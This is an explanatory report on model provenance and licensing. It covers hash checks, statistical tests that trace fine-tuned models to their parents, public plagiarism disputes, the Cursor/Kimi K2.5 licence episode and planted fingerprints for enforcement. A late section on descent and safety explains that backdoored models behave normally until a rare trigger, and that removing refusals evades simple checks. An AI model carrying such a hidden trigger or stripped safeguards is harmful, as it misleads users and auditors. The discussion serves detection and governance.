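The check is reliable only if the reference hash is, and anyone who can swap a file on a download page can probably swap the hash printed beside it. A signed manifest makes such a swap detectable. The publisher lists every file of the model with its hash and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list came from the publisher and that nobody has changed it since. The signature shows who vouches for the files but doesn't show what the model does, so someone who strips a model of its refusals can publish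 the result with a valid manifest.

Different hashes don't show how much a model has changed. Altering one weight out of 8 billion produces a completely different hash, and so does retraining the whole model. Quantization, one of the most common harmless changes on laptops, always fails the check because it rewrites nearly every stored number, even though it usually changes the model's behaviour only slightly. Even saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, reject hashes as a test of ancestry for this reason. They add that model cards and other records help only if the distributor is honest.

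A company can avoid part of the problem by quantizing its approved models itself and signing the results. But a file that isn't on its approved list could be an ordinary quantized copy from Hugging Face or a model that someone has altered to answer any request, and the hash doesn't show which.

### Comparing answers with those of unrelated models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a provenance test that needs only a model's outputs. Investigators can therefore run it on a product offered through an API, even when its maker doesn't name the underlying model, as happened with the coding tool Cursor.

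Derived models tend to answer like their parents, but unrelated models also agree some of the time, so it is hard to decide how much agreement is suspicious. In one of the study's collections, two base models chose the same next token on 64% of random prompts, so no fixed threshold would work for every pair.

The tester sends the same *T* short random prompts to the suspect model *g*, the candidate parent *f* and a set of control models, which are known not to be ancestors of *g*. The prompts avoid predictable continuations. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model adds "be". The tester records only the first token of each reply and calculates how often *f* and *g* agree:

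μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The term after the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The tester calculates the same share for *g* and each control model. If *g* derives from *f*, μ should be higher than all the control figures.

The tester then computes a p-value for each of these gaps, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates of agreement were equal. Because more comparisons create more chances to pass by luck, the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.5%, the next at most 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The tester declares *g* a derived model only if all ten comparisons pass.

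Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. One collection had 10 base models and 100 derived models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had 57 base models and 383 derived models with under 1 billion. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test had a recall of 80 to 90% and a precision of 90 to 95%, so 5 to 10% of its positive verdicts were wrong (the false discovery rate). The table gives results for fewer prompts.

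| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision falls as the number of prompts rises, even though more data usually makes a statistical test more reliable. Suppose *g* agrees with *f* on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 35%. With 500 prompts, the gap is not quite statistically significant under the 5% limit, but with 3,000 it easily is. The gap is real in both cases, but it may exist because *f* and *g* learned from similar data rather than because one is a copy of the other. The 5% limit accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts, so the test can still flag two medical models that agree because both learned medicine.

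The controls protect against that error. With only four controls chosen at random, precision dropped to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. A suspected copy of a coding model needs to be compared with other coding models. Precision was also higher, at close to 100%, when the tester checked one suspected parent instead of searching a whole collection.

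### Shared mistakes

Comparing exact tokens can also miss a close relationship between two models. A base model normally receives plain text, while its chat version receives the same text inside a template that marks the user's turn. This template can be enough to change the first token of the reply.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, avoid this by asking multiple-choice questions and recording which option the model chooses. They look for shared mistakes, because many models answer the same questions correctly and shared correct answers are therefore weak evidence of copying. They take the name from scholars who trace manuscripts by the variants passed from copy to copy.

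Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and selects 40 that the original model answers wrongly. The original must choose its wrong option by a wide margin and keep choosing it when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely make the same mistake. The suspect model then answers each question with the options in four different orders. Its score is the share of those 160 answers that match the original's.

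Selecting the questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched those of its chat version on 32 and those of the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 770 pairs of public models, of which 98 were related. At a false positive rate of 1%, Stemma identified 86 related pairs, a recall of 88%, and the 2025 test identified 19. Many of the pairs used different prompt formats, which put the 2025 test at a disadvantage. When every model received plain text, Stemma's recall was 90% and the best older method's was 82%. The 2025 test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones overall. Most of Stemma's advantage therefore seems to come from handling different formats, which matters in practice because an outsider often can't choose how a deployed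 model receives its prompts. In a further test with different system prompts, document retrieval and sampling settings, Stemma's recall was 93.5%.

The 1% false positive rate is rough because it depends on about seven of the 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma also needs the original model's probabilities for each option and a suspect that can answer multiple-choice questions. The experiments assumed that nobody had adjusted the suspect to defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a score alone.

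### Twenty derived models among a thousand

If 20 models in a collection of 1,000 derive from the same base model, a test with 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 17 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980. About 37% of the flagged models would therefore be false positives.

The 90 to 95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues reported would not carry over to this collection, because most of the models in their study were derived. The same test has lower precision when derived models are rare.

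A test with a 1% false positive rate would produce roughly 33,000 false alarms in a search of all 3.3 million repositories on Hugging Face. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test on weights and lists chance matches in large registries among the problems that still need study.

A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Output tests often go wrong because two models trained on similar data give similar answers, even though their weights can be completely different. If the owner of the 1,000 models has the files, comparing the weights of the 27 flagged models should clear most of the ten that were flagged wrongly.

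### Comparing the weights

The simplest comparison checks whether two models' weights point in the same direction. It can miss a copy because some rearrangements of a model's weights hide the resemblance without changing the model's output. Thakur and Khoury's method, the centred residual signature, accounts for these rearrangements.

A large language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the text representation it receives. Part of each block uses one weight matrix to expand the representation to a larger set of internal units and another to shrink it back. Multiplying these two matrices gives a square matrix *M* of width *d*, the width of the representation. Rearranging the internal units does not change *M*.

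Training gives *M* an unusually strong diagonal. This happens in unrelated models too, so it is no evidence of ancestry. The method removes it by subtracting the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder *R* is much more specific to one model. The method treats the entries of *R* as a long list φ, scales the list to length 1, and multiplies it entry by entry with the list from the matching block in the other model. The average of the results over all *L* blocks is the lineage score:

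score(A, B) = (1/L) Σ ⟨φₗ(A), φₗ(B)⟩

Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The method counts a model as related to an original if it scores higher against that original than every model in a set of independent ones. Thakur and Khoury tested it on 52 pairs of tiny networks and 45 pairs of small language models with about 30 million parameters. The table covers the language models.

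| Second model in the pair | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged into the weights | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30 to 70% | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled from the original, with new weights | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for a derived model was 0.855 and the highest for any other was 0.004, so the method separated the two groups perfectly, as it did on the tiny networks. A plain comparison of weights was also perfect on both benchmarks, so these results alone don't show that the new method is better. But when Thakur and Khoury rearranged the weights of four fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plain comparison lost more than 93% of its signal, while the lineage score did not change.

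A model can copy another's weights or only its behaviour. A distilled model is trained to imitate a teacher model's answers, so it may behave much like the teacher and an output test might flag it, but it inherits none of the teacher's weights. A licence that restricts modified copies would therefore need a different test from one that restricts training on a model's outputs.

Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models of the same design. Llama-2-chat scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996. CodeLlama, which had gone through long further training on code, scored 0.336. The seven independent models scored far lower than CodeLlama. Their scores are all below 0.00005 according to the paper's text, but its table lists one at 0.0004.

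The formal guarantee is much weaker than that gap suggests. With *n* independent models for comparison, the method can guarantee a false positive rate of 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5% for seven. Guaranteeing 1% would take 99 independently trained models of the same design, and most designs don't have that many. The large gap is persuasive for Llama 2, but a score of 0.05, for example, would be harder to interpret for a less common model.

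The two models must also have the same number of layers and the same width. The language-model benchmark covered quantization only down to 6 bits, while many model files on laptops use 4 bits.

Other measures of similarity have produced false matches. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, which compares models' internal activity on the same inputs, gives high scores to clearly unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) found that REEF, which also compares internal activity, gave results that depended heavily on the test data and included severe false positives. It also found that an accuser could make HuRef, which uses weights, match two unrelated models by choosing the inputs. Anyone judging a claim of copying should therefore ask for results on unrelated models and for a test that the accuser could not tune.

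### Reconstructing a family tree

A lineage score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. It also can't distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent. Knowing which came first matters when someone finds a fault in a model, because the model may have passed the fault to its descendants but not to its ancestors.

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer which model descends from which by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to certain texts. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes that task's training examples more probable, and models later fine-tuned from it keep some of the increase. For example, someone might fine-tune a base model on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tune A on translation to make model B. From A to B, only the translation examples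 become more probable, which suggests that A is B's parent. From the base model to B, the examples for both tasks become more probable, so the base model is a more distant ancestor. From B to A, the translation examples become less probable, so B is not A's parent.

The main method, TRACE-Edge, turns this into a score for each possible parent *f* and child *m*:

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δmin|)

Each δ is the average change in log-probability on one task from *f* to *m*. δ₁ is the largest change, δ₂ the second largest and δmin the lowest. The score is high only if one task improves a lot and the rest barely change. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

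Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees, each with seven or nine models. Given the original training examples, TRACE-Edge identified 74% of parents correctly. With new examples of the same tasks, it identified 56%, compared with 51% for a tree reconstructed from how often the models' next tokens agree. Random guessing would identify about 17% of parents in a tree of seven. An auditor who outsourced the fine-tuning may have the training examples, but someone investigating a stranger's model on Hugging Face usually won't.

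The experiment also assumed that the auditor knows the original base model and every task, and that no generation is missing. Real collections on Hugging Face rarely meet those conditions. When Ogawa and colleagues compared the weights directly, they recovered every link in every tree, but not which model in each linked pair was derived from the other. An organisation that holds the files should probably use the weights to find the links and use probabilities only to work out their direction.

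Merged models have several parents, so they don't fit in a family tree that gives each model one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more suitable answer, a set of possible relatives that should include all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the set leaves out unrelated models, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

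### Pangu and Qwen

Two public disputes show how such evidence fares when companies have something to lose. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, process each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", or copying a conventional model's layers into several experts and training the result further.

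*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the weights vary in each of four attention matrices in every layer, which gives four curves per model from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also tested the method on models with a known parent. NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same curves as the original, and an earlier Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from its parent still resembled it.

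These checks show that derived models tend to match, but it matters more how often unrelated models do. The method reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single number, and models with similar designs and training could easily have similar curves. Scores for pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues regard as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. A score of 0.927 is therefore suspicious but not conclusive, unless one model in each pair near 0.9 was derived from the other. Both models' weights were public, so a closer comparison of individual weights was possible.

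zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accuser also cited a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. This is evidence that Huawei reused code, which is common and often allowed, and it says little about the weights.

Huawei's research lab replied on July 5 that it had developed the model independently and had not based it on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that the accuser's analysis disappeared from GitHub but survived in a web archive. The dispute produced no verdict that both sides accepted.

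### Solar Open and GLM

The South Korean dispute lasted three days. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required them to train a model from scratch, and one team was due to be eliminated that month. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko pointed to a 96.8% similarity between parts of the models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the numbers passing through each layer.

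Upstage answered that these weights look similar in any two language models. To illustrate, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity (the measure Ko used) of 0.99 because all their numbers are positive and close to 1. But one list rises where the other falls, so subtracting each list's average first gives a similarity of −1, the lowest possible.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applies this correction to the real models and withdraws the original conclusion. After centring, the average correlation with GLM was about 0.01 for Solar Open and about 1.0 for INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air. Microsoft's Phi, an independent model, had a raw similarity of about 0.99 with GLM in the best-matching layer, the same as Solar Open. If Ko had included Phi in the original comparison, the claim would probably have looked weak.

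The corrected figure doesn't prove that Upstage trained the model from scratch. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of Solar Open, and Sionic AI warns that they can't settle the question. Upstage's records were stronger evidence. On January 2, the company presented the model's training history in a public session broadcast live on YouTube. Newsspace (2026) reports that this history included logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and treats them as proof that training began from random weights. Only the developer can produce such records, so outsiders have to ask for them.

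Like Huawei, Upstage had reused some open-source code. According to Digital Today, Upstage corrected the licence notice and said the Apache 2.0 licence allows such use. Ko apologised on January 3, explaining that the model's national importance had seemed to justify speaking out before further checks. Yoo (2026) writes in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the episode opened a wider debate about public funding for such models and how to scrutinise them.

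*National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that the image-processing part of the model from Naver, another team in the same project, had a cosine similarity above 99.5% with Alibaba's. The correlation was still above 98.9% after centring. Figures that high are strong evidence that the two models share weights in that component, but they are not evidence of shared weights in the rest of the model.

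### Descent and safety

A company that has traced an unlisted file on a laptop to Llama 2 still doesn't know whether the model is safe to use. In Thakur and Khoury's case study, Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, scored 0.995. Vicuna, which outside researchers fine-tuned on conversations that people had shared online, scored 0.996 despite its very different safety training. A provenance test has to recognise a model after fine-tuning, so it is bound to miss many of the changes that weaken safeguards.

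Missing refusals are fairly easy to test for. The company can send the same harmful requests to the file and to the original and compare how often each refuses. If the original refuses 95 out of 100 and the file refuses 8, the safeguards are largely gone, though the result doesn't show whether anyone removed them on purpose. Smaller changes need a larger test, because with 100 requests each, a difference between 95 and 90 refusals could easily be chance.

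A hidden behaviour is much harder to find, because a model with a backdoor acts normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a test with 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it. Good results on a behavioural test are therefore useful evidence of how a model handles common requests, but weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

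Scanning files for malicious software, as in the November scan of Hugging Face, doesn't fill this gap. A file that contains only weights can pass the scan, and the model can still produce sabotaged code when its input contains a trigger.

Comparing a model with its parent is more promising, because the differences between their weights show what someone changed. Ogawa and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan that detects backdoors this way, and note that it works less well without the parent's weights. If the parent is an open-weight model, the company can download its weights, but it first has to know which model the parent is.

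## Cursor, Kimi K2.5 and the enforcement of model licences

Tracing a model to its parent also shows which licence applies to it. A licence sets the terms on which people may use, change and share the weights, and it is one of the few ways a developer can control a model after people download it. In March 2026 the maker of the coding tool Cursor tested such terms by launching a product built on another developer's open-weight model without naming that model.

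### The launch of Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code inside its editor, on March 19. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credited the better results to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of text, and Cursor didn't say there whose model it had started with.

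A developer called Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request and saw an identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. Fynn wrote "At least rename the model ID" in a post that drew 2.6 million views.

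Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection the same day. He estimated that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to build Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a March 20 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and wrote that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

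Cursor has since been open about the base model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on its own code. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the team behind Kimi K2.5. The next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Did Cursor break the licence?

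Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under what it calls a Modified MIT License. The ordinary MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, adds a condition for large commercial products. If a product uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" and has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its owner must "prominently display" the model's name on the user interface.

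The clause applies if a company passes either threshold. Cursor was far below the user threshold, with just over a million users a day according to *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026). But the newsletter Natural 20 put its reported revenue at 2 billion dollars a year, or about 167 million a month, which is more than eight times the limit. Cursor's extra training doesn't exempt it, because the clause also covers derived models.

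Under the public terms, Cursor probably should have shown the model's name. But Moonshot owns the rights to the model and can offer other terms privately, and its contract with Fireworks isn't public. Moonshot's post approved the use without mentioning the display clause. It is therefore unclear whether Cursor broke its obligations, although it did leave its customers uninformed.

### Discovery, proof and remedy

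To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the use, prove that the product derives from its model, and have a remedy against the user. Moonshot's case reached only the first step, discovery, and that depended on luck. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception. Fynn thought the gap in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight", and Cursor soon closed it. If Cursor had renamed the model before launch, as Fynn advised, the request would have revealed nothing.

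Fynn could also examine a public product. If a bank fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 and ran the result on an inference server for its own staff, the model's name might appear in every log entry, but only the bank's employees could read the logs.

Fireworks was better placed than Fynn to know, because Cursor trained and ran the model on its platform. Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2* now presents the project as a success story. Hosting companies can see whose weights they run, but they have little reason to reveal a customer's plans. Yuskeselieva argues that cloud intermediaries preserve licence obligations in theory while hiding them in practice. NVIDIA, for example, offers a hosted trial of Kimi K2.5 under its own model licence and lists the Modified MIT License only as additional information. Databricks is more explicit. Its terms forbid Kimi customers to remove attribution or to use the models to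 build competing products, though Moonshot's public licence for K2 doesn't contain the second restriction.

Because Cursor admitted using Kimi K2.5, Moonshot didn't have to prove it. If Cursor had denied it, Moonshot would have had a leaked model name and perhaps some tests of Composer's answers, but not the weights, which Cursor doesn't publish. Cursor's extensive further training might also have weakened any statistical resemblance to Kimi K2.5.

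The remedy for a breach is the least certain part of enforcement. The Modified MIT License sets no penalty, no deadline for correcting a breach and no procedure for withdrawing permission. Moonshot could argue that a company that ignores a condition loses its permission and infringes copyright, but it isn't settled that copyright protects model weights. Embarrassment worked in Cursor's case. Sanger admitted the omission, and Cursor promised to name its base model next time. Moonshot also got publicity, and by July Fortune (2026) was citing Composer 2 as a sign of Moonshot's inroads into Silicon Valley.

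A Japanese case from the same week ended similarly. On March 17 Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, developed as part of a government-backed programme, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to the technology site KOCPC, the model was a version of DeepSeek V3, and Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's MIT licence file. The licence's only requirement was to keep that notice. After public criticism, Rakuten added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. Rakuten had published the model's weights and configuration, so critics could inspect the files without needing a leak.

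### What current licences require

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) sorts 500 leading models by licence. Permissive licences cover 61.4% of them, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Another 17.8% have custom licences that include an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the total, come with a separate policy of this kind. The rest include models with partly restrictive licences, such as Moonshot's.

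| Licence type | Examples | Main condition | Where a breach could become visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices | In a published copy without them |
| Attribution | Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Large products must display the model's name | On the product's interface |
| Limits on use | Llama, Gemma | Avoid the banned purposes | Only where the use itself comes to light |
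| Limits on large companies | Kimi K3 | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | In a host's public list of models |

Limits on use are the licence terms most relevant to safety and the hardest to check from outside. A model with such limits isn't "open source" as the Open Source Initiative defines it, because the definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular fields of activity.

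A company's lawyers can miss even a simple attribution clause. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in a database for licence-scanning software, classifies Moonshot's licence as "Permissive". A firm that automatically approves every licence in that category would never learn that it might have to display a name.

In July 2026, Moonshot AI published its next major model, *Kimi-K3*, under a licence that keeps the display clause and its thresholds and adds a condition for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This is much lower than the display clause's threshold of 20 million a month. The newsletter Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform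 reselling models already exceeds it.

The condition applies only where outside customers have meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. A product such as Cursor, which builds the model into particular features, would normally fall under the display clause instead. K3's licence also exempts anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner", which the 2025 text did not. If Fireworks is a certified partner, a company in Cursor's position could now omit the model's name without breaking the public licence.

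Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Moonshot loses little by exempting it, since it had no way to observe such use.

The two Kimi licences, MIT and Apache 2.0 do not require users to report what they do with a model or to admit an auditor. A company works out for itself whether it has passed a threshold, and no one checks its calculation. Developers who want reporting or audit rights have to negotiate for them. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported in August that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds. One person familiar with the talks said that data access and the auditing of token usage were still unresolved. An audit of token counts would show Moonshot how much customers used the model, which matters for billing, but not what they asked it.

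### How licence terms disappear

Many derived models carry a different licence from their parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 162 licence types on Hugging Face and tracked how licences changed from parent to derived model. The changes were mostly from commercial licences towards permissive and copyleft ones. Copyleft licences require derived works to keep the same terms. A single ordering of the licences accounted for 84% of all changes.

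This drift is surprising, because someone who modifies a model usually has no right to loosen its terms. Gemma's agreement, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, which bans uses such as making pornography. If an uploader labels a modified Gemma "MIT", the next person may never learn about the bans. Some uploaders probably want fewer restrictions, while others may just pick a familiar name from a menu.

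Developers also drop licence terms when they build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive clauses by giving the application a permissive licence. Jewitt and colleagues call this systemic non-compliance.

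The figure may overstate the number of breaches, because an application's licence often covers only its own code. For example, the developer of a small MIT-licensed program that downloads a Llama model when it starts hasn't necessarily relicensed Llama. Users can still miss the model's terms, so the practical effect is similar. Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, which suggests that software could handle much of this work if platforms and developers chose to use it.

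But such a tool needs honest and complete records. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in a form that software can read, so a conflict with a dataset's licence usually goes unnoticed. It concludes that a model's licence label is unreliable, and advises rights holders who need compliance to add contracts or restrict who can download the files.

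### Few formal cases

No lawsuit or settlement over an open-weight model's licence appears to have become public by early December 2026. The prominent court cases about AI models concern their training data.

Developers have occasionally asked Hugging Face to remove files, and the platform publishes legal requests in its *takedown-notices* repository. In July 2024 the repository's index was only 868 bytes long, enough for perhaps a dozen short entries. The folder for 2022 includes notices from two companies that develop image models, Stability AI and NovelAI. Many disputes probably never appear there, because an uploader can settle one by correcting a label. Upstage, Rakuten and Cursor all responded to public criticism within days, far sooner than a lawsuit would have achieved the same result.

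Licences may have force even without lawsuits. Moonshot can ask Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of revenue from weights that anyone can download for free, which would be hard to explain if large companies thought they could ignore the terms. These companies have lawyers, business customers and a public list of the models they sell. Willison (2026) observed that the marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers offering K3 when its weights came out. Moonshot could use that list to see who might need an agreement.

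K3's size also makes its licence easier to enforce. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, and analysts told Reuters that few customers are likely to run it on their own hardware. Most people who want it will use a hosting company, and Moonshot can negotiate with those companies. Reuters reports that it has already signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. The developer of an 8-billion-parameter model can't rely on such negotiations, because people can run the model on a laptop.

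A licence is much less effective against someone who publishes under a pseudonym. The developer can ask the platform to delete a repository but can't easily sue an unknown person. Uploaders who strip safeguards from models have little reason to worry about an acceptable-use policy, and people who use a model privately have even less.

Inside a company, the employer is better placed than the developer to enforce a model's licence. It can find the model file, look up the licence and tell staff to stop using the model, and it has a motive to do so because it may be liable for what they do. Identifying the model is enough to catch one whose licence forbids commercial use. Limits on particular uses are harder to enforce, even for the employer, because it would also need to see the prompts.

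## Planted fingerprints, permission keys and locked hardware

A licence depends on people choosing to comply. Some researchers want to build enforcement into the model file, so that a downloaded model works properly only with its owner's permission. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for Open-access, Monetizable and Loyal, gives the most complete version of this idea.

### Permission for every prompt

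Open access means that anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Monetizable means that the owner can charge for each use. Loyal means that the model answers well only after a check that the request complies with the owner's rules. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), a later paper by three of the same researchers, uses "loyal" more broadly, for a model that the community behind it owns, controls and aligns with the community's values.

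In the ideal design, the user's software computes a short code h(x) from the prompt x and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it combines the code with a secret key k and returns a permission token:

p = σ(h(x), k)

The user then runs the model on the prompt and token together. The answer is nearly the same as the original model's if the token is valid, and poor otherwise. Each token works for only one prompt, so a user can't stock up on tokens before going offline.

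Cheng and colleagues suggest using a cryptographic commitment for h(x), which ties the token to the prompt without revealing the text. This protects privacy, but the owner can't tell a request for a birthday poem from a request for malware. The owner could still count requests, charge for them and refuse a banned customer. To enforce a rule about content, the owner would need to see the prompt or build a filter into the model.

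The simplest way to require a token is to put a check in front of an ordinary model, but anyone who can read the weights can run them without the check. Cheng and colleagues describe five constructions meant to entangle the check with the model's calculations so that removing it would take as much work as retraining.

| Construction | How it controls use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Scrambles the program to hide the check | Available, but skilled attackers can undo it |
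| Trusted hardware | Decrypts the weights only inside a protected processor | On the market |
| Homomorphic encryption | Computes on encrypted data, and only the owner can decrypt the answer | Far too slow for large language models |
| Hybrid | Protects a small core strongly and obfuscates the rest | A design whose strength depends on its parts |
| OML 1.0 | Uses planted fingerprints to catch unlicensed services afterwards | Built and tested |

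Homomorphic encryption often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about three hours to twelve days.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that OML would be possible with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two versions that do the same thing. That remains theoretical for models of this size. They prove that no construction is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers can serve as training data for a copy. The number of answers that is enough to learn a model grows as

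N ≈ C (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where *d* measures the model's complexity, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the chance of failure and *C* is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. An owner who relies on this limit has to cap how many answers each customer can buy, which is awkward for a business that sells them.

### How to plant a fingerprint

OML 1.0 lets the model run without a token. Companies that want to host it sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then send secret prompts to public services. If a service gives the planted response and has no matching record of the request, its operator loses money from the deposit.

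If an operator fails to report a share α of requests and the inspectors send *n* secret prompts, the chance of catching the operator is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With 5% of requests unreported, 60 prompts give a 95% chance. That assumes every fingerprint still works; if only 60% do, the chance drops to 84%.

OML 1.0 doesn't meet Cheng and colleagues' own definition of loyalty, which requires a check before the model answers, because it acts only afterwards. This makes it better suited to collecting fees than to preventing harm. It also works only if inspectors can query the model, which they can't do when it runs on an employee's laptop.

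*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, explains how to plant fingerprints in large numbers. The method begins by having a language model write 16-token prompts in natural English. Random strings would do less damage to the fingerprinted model, but a service could easily recognise and block them.

The owner then chooses a response to each prompt. The program ranks every possible next token by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the total probability, and picks one of the next three at random. This produces responses that are sensible but unusual. For example, if the prompt asks about Germany's official language, the planted response might be "Deutsch" where most models would answer "German". On average, the original model gave the chosen token a probability of 1.4%.

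Next, the owner fine-tunes the model on these pairs. To preserve the model's other abilities, the team mixed in ordinary text from the original model and averaged the new weights with the old ones after each training step.

To test a suspect service, the owner sends *M* secret prompts and counts the matching responses. An unrelated model has no way to know which of the *k* candidate tokens the owner picked, so it should match at most one time in *k* on average. If the owner claims the model only when there are more than *m* matches, then

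false positive rate ≤ exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²]

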